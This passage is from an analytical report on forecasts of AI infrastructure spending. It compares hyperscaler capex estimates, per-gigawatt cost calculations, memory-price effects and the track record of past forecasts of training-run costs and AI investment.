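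Goldman Sachs has published two totals for cumulative spending. *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role in Data Center* (2026) reports that the bank's equity analysts expect the large technology companies to spend $5.3 trillion from 2025 through 2030. Business Today names the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) gives a total of $7.6 trillion for chips, data centres and power across the whole industry from 2026 to 2031. Lee and Greenbaum describe their work as a framework for comparing scenarios, not a forecast. News reports tend to omit this caveat, and Business Today also shortened the period from six years to five.

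Most forecasters stop at 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports an October forecast by the market-research firm TrendForce that nine cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, would spend 60% more in 2027 than in 2026. For the five largest US hyperscalers, Eastmoney's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) gives a September Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion for 2027, and Goldman's strategists forecast slightly more. Estimates reported after the autumn earnings season were similar. Bank of America's went up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and the rating agency Moody's thought spending could pass $1 trillion, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Goldman's estimate of worldwide AI investment, reported in World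 Journal's *AI投資降溫？*, is higher because it covers more investors.

| Publisher | Date | What it counts | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Oct 2026 | Capex of nine cloud companies | $957 billion; over $1.5 trillion | 2026; 2027 |
| Wall Street consensus | Sept 2026 | Capex of five US hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs strategists | Sept 2026 | AI infrastructure spending of the same five | $1.2 trillion | 2027 |
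| Bank of America | Autumn 2026 | Hyperscaler capex | up to $1.16 trillion | 2027 |
| Moody's | Late 2026 | Capex of five US hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over $800 billion; over $1 trillion | 2026; 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs | Nov 2026 | AI investment worldwide | $1.1 trillion; $1.8 trillion | 2026; 2027 |
| Dell'Oro Group | Feb 2026 | All data-centre capex worldwide | $1.7 trillion | 2030 only |
| Goldman Sachs | June 2026 | Capex of four US companies | $5.3 trillion | Running total, 2025–2030 |
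| JPMorgan | June 2026 | AI-related capex worldwide | $5.5 trillion | Running total, through 2030 |
| Lee and Greenbaum | May 2026 | AI chips, data centres and power worldwide | $7.6 trillion | Running total, 2026–2031 |

Some forecasts use a third kind of number, the annualised rate, which is what a year's spending would total if it stayed at the pace of a given moment. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports that Goldman expects spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach an annualised rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027. If spending rises from month to month, the total for 2027 would be lower.

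The long-range totals look low beside the forecasts for 2027. The four companies covered by Goldman's $5.3 trillion total spent roughly $0.4 trillion in 2025 and plan to spend about $0.73 trillion in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. That would leave about $3.2 trillion of Goldman's total for 2028 to 2030, or a little over $1 trillion a year, so spending would almost stop growing after 2027.

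Goldman expects the growth rate of AI capex to peak in the first half of 2027, while the amounts keep rising. But the age of the long-range figures probably matters more than this slowdown. Lee and Greenbaum used March 2026 estimates of Nvidia's sales, and their baseline reaches $1.6 trillion a year only in 2031. By November, Goldman was forecasting $1.8 trillion of worldwide AI investment for 2027. Differences in definition seem unlikely to explain a gap of four years. The headline totals alone are therefore a poor basis for estimating a growth rate up to 2030.

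### Forecasts built from guidance and orders

To forecast next year's capex, analysts usually add up the guidance companies give investors, then estimate spending by companies that give less guidance. In October 2026, Amazon's guidance for the year was about $220 billion, Alphabet's $195–205 billion, Microsoft's $170 billion and Meta's $135–145 billion. If TrendForce started from the same numbers, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu must account for roughly $220–240 billion of its $957 billion.

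This works less well for 2027. Amazon has told investors only that it will spend "meaningfully more" that year, and Alphabet that its capex will "increase significantly". Forecasters have to turn these phrases into numbers, and analysts' estimates have tended to be too low. In late 2025, the consensus for 2026 was still $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs.

Existing orders are some evidence of spending in later years. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026, and a further $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. These contracts run for several years and include energy and inventory, so they don't show how much Alphabet will spend in any particular year. Suppliers' order books cover a shorter period. Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in the quarter to the end of July and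 had a backlog of $95 billion, almost a year and a half of deliveries at that pace.

Suppliers also make forecasts. In August, Colette Kress of Nvidia predicted that the five largest hyperscalers would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on a German investment site. That is higher than every estimate in the table for US companies. Nvidia sees orders that outside analysts don't, but it also benefits when investors expect its customers to keep buying.

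Goldman Sachs has checked its estimate of current spending in two other ways. Its economists measured how far the profits of companies exposed to the AI build-out had exceeded 2022 projections, and separately used government statistics and trade data. Both methods gave about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, and just under $600 billion in the United States. The current level of spending is therefore fairly well established, and most of the uncertainty is about how fast it will grow.

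### Forecasts built from gigawatts

Builders describe the size of a data centre by the power it can draw, so the other method is to predict how many gigawatts of capacity the world will add and multiply by the cost of one gigawatt. McKinsey, for example, assumes that AI will need 156 gigawatts by 2030, of which companies will add 125 between 2025 and 2030. It estimates that the added capacity will cost $5.2 trillion, or about $42 billion per gigawatt.

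Lee and Greenbaum publish enough of their inputs to work out a similar figure. They assume that an Nvidia chip of the Rubin generation costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts. They also assume that a site uses 1.2 times as much electricity as its computing equipment, with the remainder going mostly to cooling. For a site that draws one gigawatt in total:

*power for computing: 1,000 megawatts ÷ 1.2 ≈ 833 megawatts*

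*number of chips: 833 megawatts ÷ 3,000 watts ≈ 278,000*

*chips and servers: 278,000 × $80,500 ≈ $22.4 billion*

*data centre: 1,000 megawatts × $15 million ≈ $15 billion*

*new power supply: 1,000,000 kilowatts × $2,500 ≈ $2.5 billion*

The total is about $40 billion, and chips and servers make up 56% of it. If the $15 million per megawatt applies only to the power that reaches the computing equipment, the data centre costs $12.5 billion and the total falls to about $37 billion.

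At $40 billion per gigawatt, McKinsey's 125 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, close to its own figure. Forecasters thus seem to agree closely on the cost of a gigawatt, and it is harder to predict how many gigawatts companies will build. The median LEAP expert's forecast for hyperscale data centres implies 56 more gigawatts between 2024 and 2030. At the same price, these would cost about $2.2 trillion, less than half of McKinsey's total, even though LEAP's question included capacity for ordinary cloud services. But the question left out smaller sites, which may explain part of the difference.

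Lee and Greenbaum's calculation combines the two methods. They start with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and assume it makes up 75% of all spending on AI computing. They then work out how many chips that spending would buy and how much construction and power the chips would need. With their inputs, each dollar of expected Nvidia revenue implies up to $2.40 of AI investment, or somewhat less where new chips go into existing buildings. The $7.6 trillion therefore largely reflects stock analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales.

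### What the totals assume

Lee and Greenbaum consider the useful life of chips the most influential assumption. Estimates are typically four to six years, compared with about 20 for buildings and 25 or more for power equipment. Suppose the one-gigawatt site opens in 2026. If its chips last four years, the owner has to replace them in 2030, which adds $22.4 billion at today's prices and brings total spending by the end of 2031 to about $62 billion. If they last six years, the owner replaces them in 2032, and the total through 2031 stays at $40 billion. A forecast that counts only added gigawatts leaves out these replacements.

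Chip life has a different effect in a forecast that starts from chip sales, as Lee and Greenbaum's does. The sales estimate already fixes how much companies spend on chips. If chips have a shorter life, more of the new ones replace old ones, so the world's stock of compute grows more slowly for the same money. Two forecasters who agree on total spending can therefore disagree about how much compute will exist in 2030.

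Construction costs are another source of uncertainty. Traditional cloud data centres cost around $10 million per megawatt, but Lee and Greenbaum estimate that the next generation of AI sites will cost $15–20 million. The top of that range would add $5 billion to the cost of the example site.

A forecast's total also depends on which companies it includes. For 2026, J.P. Morgan gives hyperscaler capex as $697 billion, the consensus figure it published in August for five named companies was $791 billion, and TrendForce forecasts $957 billion for nine companies. None of these three totals appears to include SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is more than any of the four big cloud companies plans to spend in 2026, and at $40 billion per gigawatt it would pay for about seven gigawatts.

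Some of the spending on a company's data centres appears in its partners' accounts. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion in total, and it will lease the sites when they open in 2028 and 2029. Its partners pay for the other 80%, so a forecast based on Meta's own capex leaves out about $33 billion of construction for its use. But adding the partners' spending to Meta's later lease payments would count the same buildings twice.

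Companies can also pay for compute before they can use it. TrendForce attributes part of its higher forecast for 2027 to advance payments, which some suppliers now require. In June, Goldman's chief credit strategist, Amanda Lynam, observed that estimates of hyperscaler capex were growing much faster than actual data-centre construction. If the delay between paying for chips and using them grows, a model that assumes a fixed delay will predict that the compute becomes available earlier than it does.

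### How memory prices raise spending without adding compute

AI servers need large amounts of memory, which became much more expensive in 2026. In April Gartner (2026) forecast that the price of DRAM, the main type of working memory, would rise by 125% over the year. By August, Gartner expected memory makers to take in $837 billion in 2026, more than half of all semiconductor revenue. When memory costs more, a company that buys the same servers reports higher capex without getting more computing power.

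TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) attributes about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion capex outlook to rising component costs. TrendForce put Microsoft's spending growth at about 130%. Without the price increases, the same purchases would have cost about $165 billion, and growth would have been about 100%. A modeller who multiplied the higher growth rate by the usual yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar would overestimate Microsoft's compute purchases.

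TrendForce's revenue forecast for AI servers also doesn't separate growth in compute from higher component prices. It expects revenue to grow from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number of servers shipped grows by almost 36%, so revenue per server must rise by about 41%. Some of that increase reflects better machines, since a new rack-scale system performs far more operations than the servers it replaces. Some reflects higher prices for memory and other parts, which don't add compute.

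IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports that Baron Fung, an analyst at the research firm Dell’Oro, thought some customers had bought early to avoid price rises expected later in the year. If so, growth in early 2026 would overstate the underlying trend.

Lee and Greenbaum argue that memory makes little difference to their long-run total. They found only a modest effect when they varied the amount of memory per chip by 25% or more, and they expect prices to return to normal as manufacturers add capacity. This may well be right for a six-year total, but it is less reassuring about the next two years because, according to Moody's, manufacturers have already sold almost all of their AI memory for 2027 and 2028. The test also varied the quantity of memory, not its price, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if the price doubled.

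Cheaper chips could have the opposite effect. Nvidia's gross margin on data-centre chips is about 75%. A competitor that could make an equivalent chip at the same cost and accept a 50% margin could charge half as much. Lee and Greenbaum assume in their baseline that buyers would respond to lower prices by buying more chips, so total spending would stay about the same while compute rose.

### Developers' own plans

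Much of the compute that developers plan to rent appears in these forecasts as other companies' capex. OpenAI's longer-term plans are tied partly to Stargate, a project announced in January 2025 to invest up to $500 billion in US data centres and energy over four years. That figure is a maximum, and the money comes site by site. J.P. Morgan, for example, arranged $9.6 billion of construction loans for the campus in Abilene, Texas.

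At the gigawatt example's price of $40 billion per gigawatt, Stargate's $500 billion would pay for about 12.5 gigawatts. If chips last five years, buildings 20 and power equipment 25, each gigawatt depreciates by about $5.3 billion a year, nearly all of it from the chips. The whole project would then depreciate by about $66 billion a year, and tenants would have to cover that as well as electricity, interest and the owners' profit. Depreciation alone would exceed the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, so the full project makes sense only if OpenAI or other tenants are paying much more for compute by the end of the decade.

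Meta's plans depend on efficiency as well as spending. It told investors that its Muse models are very expensive to run but that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds, it could serve many more users from the same data centres, or serve the same number and use the spare capacity for training. A capex forecast does not show which it will choose.

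### Is the spending itself a forecast of advanced AI?

Some observers treat companies' spending on AI as evidence about how soon advanced AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, calls this the "market weight signal". Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, which the report considers an implicit forecast. Unlike most survey respondents, these companies lose a great deal of money if they are wrong.

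Sarma and colleagues add that earlier AI booms never approached this scale. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Comparing one project with the infrastructure budgets of four giant companies exaggerates the difference, though.

The companies' own predictions are less clear. Most of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes to servers and networking equipment, which have to earn back their cost within about six years, or by the early 2030s. Goldman's strategists calculate that the five largest US hyperscalers would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their planned spending. AI could plausibly earn that much by being very useful, even if it couldn't do most people's jobs. Amazon, the largest spender of the four, justifies its plans by predicting that its cloud business will grow by more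 than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald found no mention of "superintelligence" in the latest earnings discussions of either Amazon or Google. These companies have openly bet on strong demand for computing over the next several years, which is compatible with a wide range of dates for transformative AI.

Sarma and colleagues give three reasons for caution, one of which is that a company may invest because it fears a rival. Suppose that falling behind a competitor with transformative AI would cost a company $2 trillion, and that another $100 billion of data centres would prevent this. The investment is worth making if the company thinks there is more than a 5% chance of such AI arriving in time. An observer who sees only the $100 billion cannot tell whether the company's estimate is 6% or 90%. Fear of rivals also makes companies' decisions depend on each other, since one bold investor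 can push the others to follow.

They also object that the firms investing the most often make the boldest claims about timelines, so the claims and the spending reinforce each other. The link is less direct than this suggests, because the prediction they quote, of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, comes from Anthropic, while the $300 billion comes from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. But developers and cloud companies are closely connected. Cloud companies build data centres partly because developers sign contracts for them, and Microsoft and Alphabet both agreed to be anchor investors in Anthropic's share offering. If a cloud company builds because it believes a developer's forecast, its spending adds little independent evidence for that forecast.

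The remaining objection, that a few very rich companies may have no better use for their money, was more convincing when they could pay for data centres out of spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Continuing to invest without a surplus suggests more conviction than spending one does, though the conviction could still be that they must keep up with rivals.

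Shareholders also have money at stake, and they seem less sure. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value after their autumn results, largely because investors doubted the returns on AI spending. Slowing growth in Google's search business also contributed, so the fall doesn't reflect opinion about AI alone. Still, if capex counts as a forecast backed by money, so do share prices, and that week's fall suggested lower expectations for AI returns.

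These objections matter little to a model that uses spending only to estimate compute, because a chip performs the same number of operations whether its buyer acted out of fear or conviction. They matter when someone uses the same spending twice, first as an input that makes the forecast date of transformative AI earlier and then as separate evidence that investors expect an early date.

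## How accurate have investment forecasts been?

Most AI spending forecasts that can now be checked were too low, one by a factor of about ten. But Goldman Sachs predicted one year's private investment almost exactly, and the head of an AI company predicted far more spending on training than seems to have occurred. All of these forecasts cover the same few years of the same boom, so they are weaker evidence of forecasters' accuracy than the same number of forecasts from different periods would be.

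### The most expensive training run of 2024

In the 2022 tournament (question 46), the median superforecaster expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million. The best candidate for that experiment is GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024. The midpoint of Epoch AI's ranges puts its cost at about $390 million, 11 times the superforecasters' median and 6.5 times the experts'.

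There seems to be no official answer to compare with this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions that now have known outcomes. It mentions AI progress indicators among the subjects of these questions, but it reports AI results only for three benchmarks and a mathematics competition, and gives no figure for training costs.

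The forecasts were probably too low even if Epoch AI's inputs contain errors. The 10th percentile for GPT-4.5's cost is about $205 million. Halving that to allow for the gap between cloud prices and amortised cost still leaves more than $100 million, whereas the superforecasters' median 95th percentile was $70 million. The choice of model matters more. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so a judge who counted only models released by the end of 2024, at amortised cost, might get a figure not far above GPT-4's $40 million. But the question asked about spending on an experiment and did not mention a release.

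Part of the error was about the present. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, points out that the superforecasters' $35 million was probably too low on the day they submitted it. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before forecasting closed. At the cloud prices used for GPT-4.5, that run cost about $80 million. The superforecasters' elevenfold error therefore breaks down as

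*390 ÷ 35 = (80 ÷ 35) × (390 ÷ 80) ≈ 2.3 × 4.9.*

The first factor comes from not knowing about GPT-4, and the second from the growth that followed it. The experts' median was much closer to GPT-4's cost, so nearly all of their error came from missing the later growth.

Participants could have done better with what they knew, though not well. One team put recent training costs at about $10 million, on the evidence of models such as PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. Growth of 2.4 times a year from that base would have given roughly $100 million by the end of 2024. That is nearly three times the superforecasters' median but only about a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4.5. (Cottier and colleagues did not publish the 2.4 figure until 2024, so this exercise has some benefit of hindsight.)

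Forecasters on Metaculus came closer on a similar question. Only one date has resolved in Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following*. The crowd's median for that date was $127.7 million, and the official result was $178 million, within the crowd's middle range of $60 million to $214 million. The medians for the next two dates were $379 million and $873 million, so the crowd expected the record to more than double from each date to the next. A forecast's score can also depend heavily on which estimate the judges choose. If the tournament's judges settled on $178 million for question 46, the superforecasters' median would be too low by a factor of five instead of eleven.

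### Is a billion-dollar training run on schedule?

Cottier and colleagues expected a publicly announced billion-dollar model by the start of 2027. They reasoned that GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million, growing 2.4 times a year, would reach $1 billion in about 3.7 years.

The largest runs kept up with the trend until at least mid-2025. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the trend stood at about $215 million. Half of the model's estimated cloud price is $195 million. I halve it because estimates based on rental prices and those based on depreciation plus electricity differed by a factor of two on average in Cottier and colleagues' data. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the trend had reached about $310 million, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. Epoch AI got the same figure from the rental price of 246 million chip-hours as from depreciation plus electricity.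 If the two methods now tend to agree, there is no reason to halve GPT-4.5's cost, and that model was well above the trend too. However, the Grok 4 estimate rests largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the model's exact position relative to the trend is uncertain.

Published estimates since then have been below the trend. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. With data to July 2026, he estimates that this cost has risen roughly tenfold in the 40 months since GPT-4, or about 2 times a year. On the trend, it would have risen more than eighteenfold, to about $740 million. The record would have to at least double in the second half of 2026 to reach $1 billion by the start of 2027.

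Judging by the published record, the first billion-dollar training run will probably come later than forecast, perhaps by less than a year. A developer may already have completed a run of that size without outsiders being able to estimate its cost. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, and a tenth of the research spending goes to final training runs, OpenAI would have $2.5 billion for final runs. A $1 billion run would take 40% of that. In 2024, GPT-4.5 took about 80% of OpenAI's spending on final runs. Funding is therefore probably sufficient, and the uncertainty is mainly about whether a developer chose to spend that much on a single run and whether the public would find out.

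Faster extrapolations have been less accurate. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, thought training costs were roughly tripling each year (Fortune, 2024). At that rate, the record training cost would have passed $1 billion in early 2026. In August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" (Fortune, 2024). The largest known training runs of 2024 and 2025 cost about $390 million and $490 million, so his figures were too high by factors of at least 2.6 and about 20.

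Amodei may have meant a broader cost. Cottier and colleagues take his figure for 2024 to be an amortised cost, but the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, so a billion-dollar cluster would have been quite ordinary by 2024. Whichever he meant, knowing his own company's plans did not give him an accurate forecast of what developers would spend on a training run. Insiders also have an interest in persuading investors that the next model will need a lot of money.

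### Private investment

The LEAP panel's forecasts are for 2027 and 2030, so it is too early to score them, but early evidence suggests they were too low. Private AI investment in 2025 was $344.7 billion, or roughly $290 billion in the 2021 dollars that Our World in Data uses. This is 45% above the median forecast for 2027 and about 11% above the median forecast for 2030. It also exceeds the $260 billion that the typical expert gave as a 75th percentile for 2027.

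For the 2027 median to be correct, investment would have to fall by nearly a third from its 2025 level. This is plausible, since investment fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2023. Large deals make it less likely, because six rounds the size of OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 would reach the median on their own. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 are also three times what it paid in 2025, which suggests that developers still need a lot of outside money. On the other hand, Anthropic has been preparing a share offering, and the series would not count money the company raised in the offering or afterwards.

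The experts answered in autumn 2025, when three quarters of that record year had passed. Murphy and colleagues measure the forecasts against the $130 billion reported for 2024, the latest full-year total. As with GPT-4 in the tournament, the quantity being forecast had already changed a lot since the latest published figure.

The most accurate forecast comes from the same series. In 2023, Goldman Sachs predicted private investment of $132 billion for 2024, and the reported figure was $130 billion. But the $130 billion is in 2021 dollars. If Goldman meant current dollars, the figure to compare is Stanford's $151.5 billion, and the forecast was 13% too low, which is still good. Goldman's forecasts for the years on either side were less accurate. Its forecast for 2023 was $17 billion, or about 18%, too high. Its forecast of $158 billion for 2025, when investment rose sharply, was only a little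 over half of the actual total.

### Wall Street's capex estimates

Stock analysts revise their forecasts every few months, so changes in their views can be measured before the final result is known. Barron's (2026) compared more than a decade of capex estimates for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Analysts had raised their consensus for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183% from their initial estimates, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade.

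| Company | Increase in the fiscal 2027 capex estimate |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% (from $82 billion to $301 billion) |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

The 183% is a simple average of the five percentages, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon, which spends far more. Still, all five revisions are the largest in at least a decade. Analysts' first estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending was less than half of what the company now plans to spend in 2026.

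A revised forecast may also be wrong, so the size of a revision doesn't measure the original forecast's error. The forecasts for 2026 can be partly checked against actual spending. In late 2025, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion. Barron's reports that the hyperscalers spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026 and that analysts expected another $469 billion in the second half, for a total of $799 billion. If the two totals cover the same companies, analysts' forecast for the following year was about a third too low. Higher memory prices explain some of the difference, so analysts underestimated the growth in purchased compute by less than this.

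The companies have also underestimated their own spending, even though they set the budgets. In July 2026, Alphabet raised the top of its spending guidance for the year by 8%, from $190 billion to $205 billion. That increase was much smaller than the analysts' revisions.

The usual upward revision of 33% suggests that analysts tended to start too low even before the boom. Adding a third to the current 2027 consensus of more than $1 trillion would not correct for this, because the 33% is measured from the initial estimate and analysts have already made most of their changes for that year. Even so, Goldman's US strategists called the 2027 consensus "likely too conservative", and Beth Kindig of the investment research firm I/O Fund considered projections for the coming year "still too low".

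### The tournament's wider record

The tournament covered many subjects besides spending, so its 38 resolved questions measure participants' general forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly at the 3rd percentile.

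However, individual participants did not beat two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that simple methods did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than extending the trend.

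Participants' forecasts about AI were particularly poor. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models reached on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and the reading benchmark QuALITY. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. The experts' forecasts of training costs were also closer, so they seem to have understood AI somewhat better, although the two groups were equally accurate overall.

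The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which were too high by factors of 32 and 60. These errors are larger than those either group made on question 46.

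### Why were so many forecasts of AI spending low?

Dividing the outcome by the forecast puts the results on a common scale. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Predicted | Best estimate of outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, largest run by end of 2024 | $35 million | $390 million | 11 |
| XPT experts, same question | $60 million | $390 million | 6.5 |
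| Metaculus, first date to resolve | $127.7 million | $178 million | 1.4 |
| Amodei, largest run of 2024 | over $1 billion | $390 million | under 0.4 |
| Amodei, largest run of 2025 | $10 billion | $490 million | 0.05 |
| Goldman Sachs, private investment in 2024 | $132 billion | $130 billion | 0.98 |
| Goldman Sachs, private investment in 2025 | $158 billion | $290 billion | 1.8 |
| Analysts, hyperscaler capex in 2026 | $527 billion | $799 billion, partly forecast | 1.5 |

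An inability to grasp exponential growth, though a popular explanation, does not fully account for the underestimates. It should have led the tournament's participants to underestimate carbon capture too, but they overestimated it enormously.

Anchoring, in which forecasters start from a familiar number and don't move far enough away from it, fits the evidence better. In the tournament, the starting number was itself a large source of the error. A superforecaster who believed that big runs cost $10 million and answered $35 million was predicting fast growth, at nearly 80% a year until the end of 2024. LEAP's experts likewise had a full-year total that was about to more than double. In a fast-growing field, a figure that is one or two years old can already be wrong by a factor of two or more.

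Forecasters' expectation that growth would return to a more normal rate explains more of the LEAP result, and it was understandable so soon after the slump of 2021 to 2023. The tournament's results suggest that extending a trend is hard to beat on average, but forecasters still have to choose the right trend. One tournament team rejected a steep trend that would have given a forecast far too high.

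The narrow definitions of these quantities do not fully explain why the forecasts were too low. LEAP's series leaves out most data-centre spending, but the 2025 figure that exceeded the panel's median forecast comes from the same series. Question 46 was also narrow, yet the largest single run cost several times the median forecast.

Even a good forecaster's median will sometimes be too low by a large factor, because spending can turn out ten times higher than expected but cannot fall below zero. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was a more serious problem than their low median. They gave only a 5% chance that a training run would cost more than $70 million, when OpenAI had probably already paid about that much for GPT-4.

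### What the results imply for 2050

The outcomes of these eight forecasts are correlated, because training costs, private investment and capex all rose as investors and technology companies became much more enthusiastic about AI after 2022. The record revisions for all five hyperscalers are therefore closer to one observation than to five. A forecaster who was optimistic about AI regardless of the evidence would have scored well over this period, but could score badly if there were a crash in 2027.

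The tournament's results don't show whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The comparison covers beliefs about catastrophes, so it doesn't directly test whether people who forecast next year's spending well will also forecast spending in 2050 well. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030 and will give the first evidence about forecasts made about eight years ahead.

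Some of the forecasts for 2050 nevertheless already look too low. Read literally, question 46 asks about the largest experiment up to a given date, so the answer cannot fall over time, even if investment crashes. Applying the superforecasters' low and high growth rates to their $35 million gives $175 million and about $525 million for 2050. GPT-4.5 probably cost more than the first figure, and Grok 4 cost nearly as much as the second. The same calculation for the experts gives about $250 million and about $6 billion, so the top of their range is still far above Grok 4's cost.

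Their growth rates could still be right from here on. If the record cost of a training run grew by 11% a year from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, it would reach about $6.7 billion in 2050. The results since 2022 are good evidence that the starting figure should be much higher than $35 million, but weak evidence about growth in the 2030s and 2040s. Growth of 2.4 times a year cannot last that long. Starting from Grok 4, it would lead to a trillion-dollar training run by about 2034, which is nearly as much as analysts expect the five largest hyperscalers to spend on everything in 2027. The forecasters who expected a slowdown will be right at some point, and the accuracy of their forecasts for 2050 depends mostly on when growth slows.

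## What could stop spending on AI from growing?

TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and 60% more in 2027. If their spending kept growing at that rate, in 2030 it would reach

*$957 billion × 1.6<sup>4</sup> ≈ $6.3 trillion.*

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grows by 5% a year in current dollars, it will be about $146 trillion in 2030. If the nine companies' capex grows by 60% a year, it will rise from 0.8% of world output in 2026 to 4.3% in 2030 and about 35% in 2035, which is close to the share of its output that the United States spent on the Second World War in 1944. Capex growth of 60% a year therefore has to end within about a decade, and probably much sooner.

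### How the spending compares with earlier building booms

The available comparisons are for the United States. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that the country will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. He assumes that companies will finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at his price of $41 billion per gigawatt. The rest is for projects that they will complete later. In an earlier draft from March, he estimated $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP.

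| Programme | Average share of US output | Share in the peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 6.0% |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 2.0% |
| Telecoms | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.2% |
| Manhattan Project | – | about 0.4% |
| Apollo programme | – | about 0.4% |
| AI infrastructure, projected | 3.6% (2025–2032) | – |

The historical averages come from the March draft. The September version's averages are somewhat different, at 2.2% for railways and a little over 1% each for highways and telecoms, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. The peak shares for railways, highways and telecoms come from an investor's blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, and are less reliable. The post puts AI infrastructure at $500 billion in 2024, about twice what the four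 largest cloud companies spent on everything that year. The figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual estimates.

AI spending already far exceeds spending on the great government research projects, and railways are the only peacetime building programme in the table on a similar scale. According to Goldman Sachs's figures for 2026, about 60% of the world's AI investment is in the United States. If the same share held for the $6.3 trillion in 2030, US investment would be $3.8 trillion, or roughly a tenth of US output, well above the railways' peak.

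US spending would reach Van Nieuwerburgh's projected total if it grew about 28% a year from Goldman's estimate of just under $600 billion for 2026. A boom could therefore break every peacetime record in the table while growing at less than half the rate that TrendForce predicts for 2027.

### Cash flow and debt

Until recently, the large technology companies paid for data centres out of operating cash flow, the money a business generates before it invests. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had capital expenditure (capex) of $556.9 billion, more than their operating cash flow of $542.9 billion, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). This was the first time capex had exceeded cash flow in records going back to 2011. Capex had doubled in a year, while cash flow had grown by 29%.

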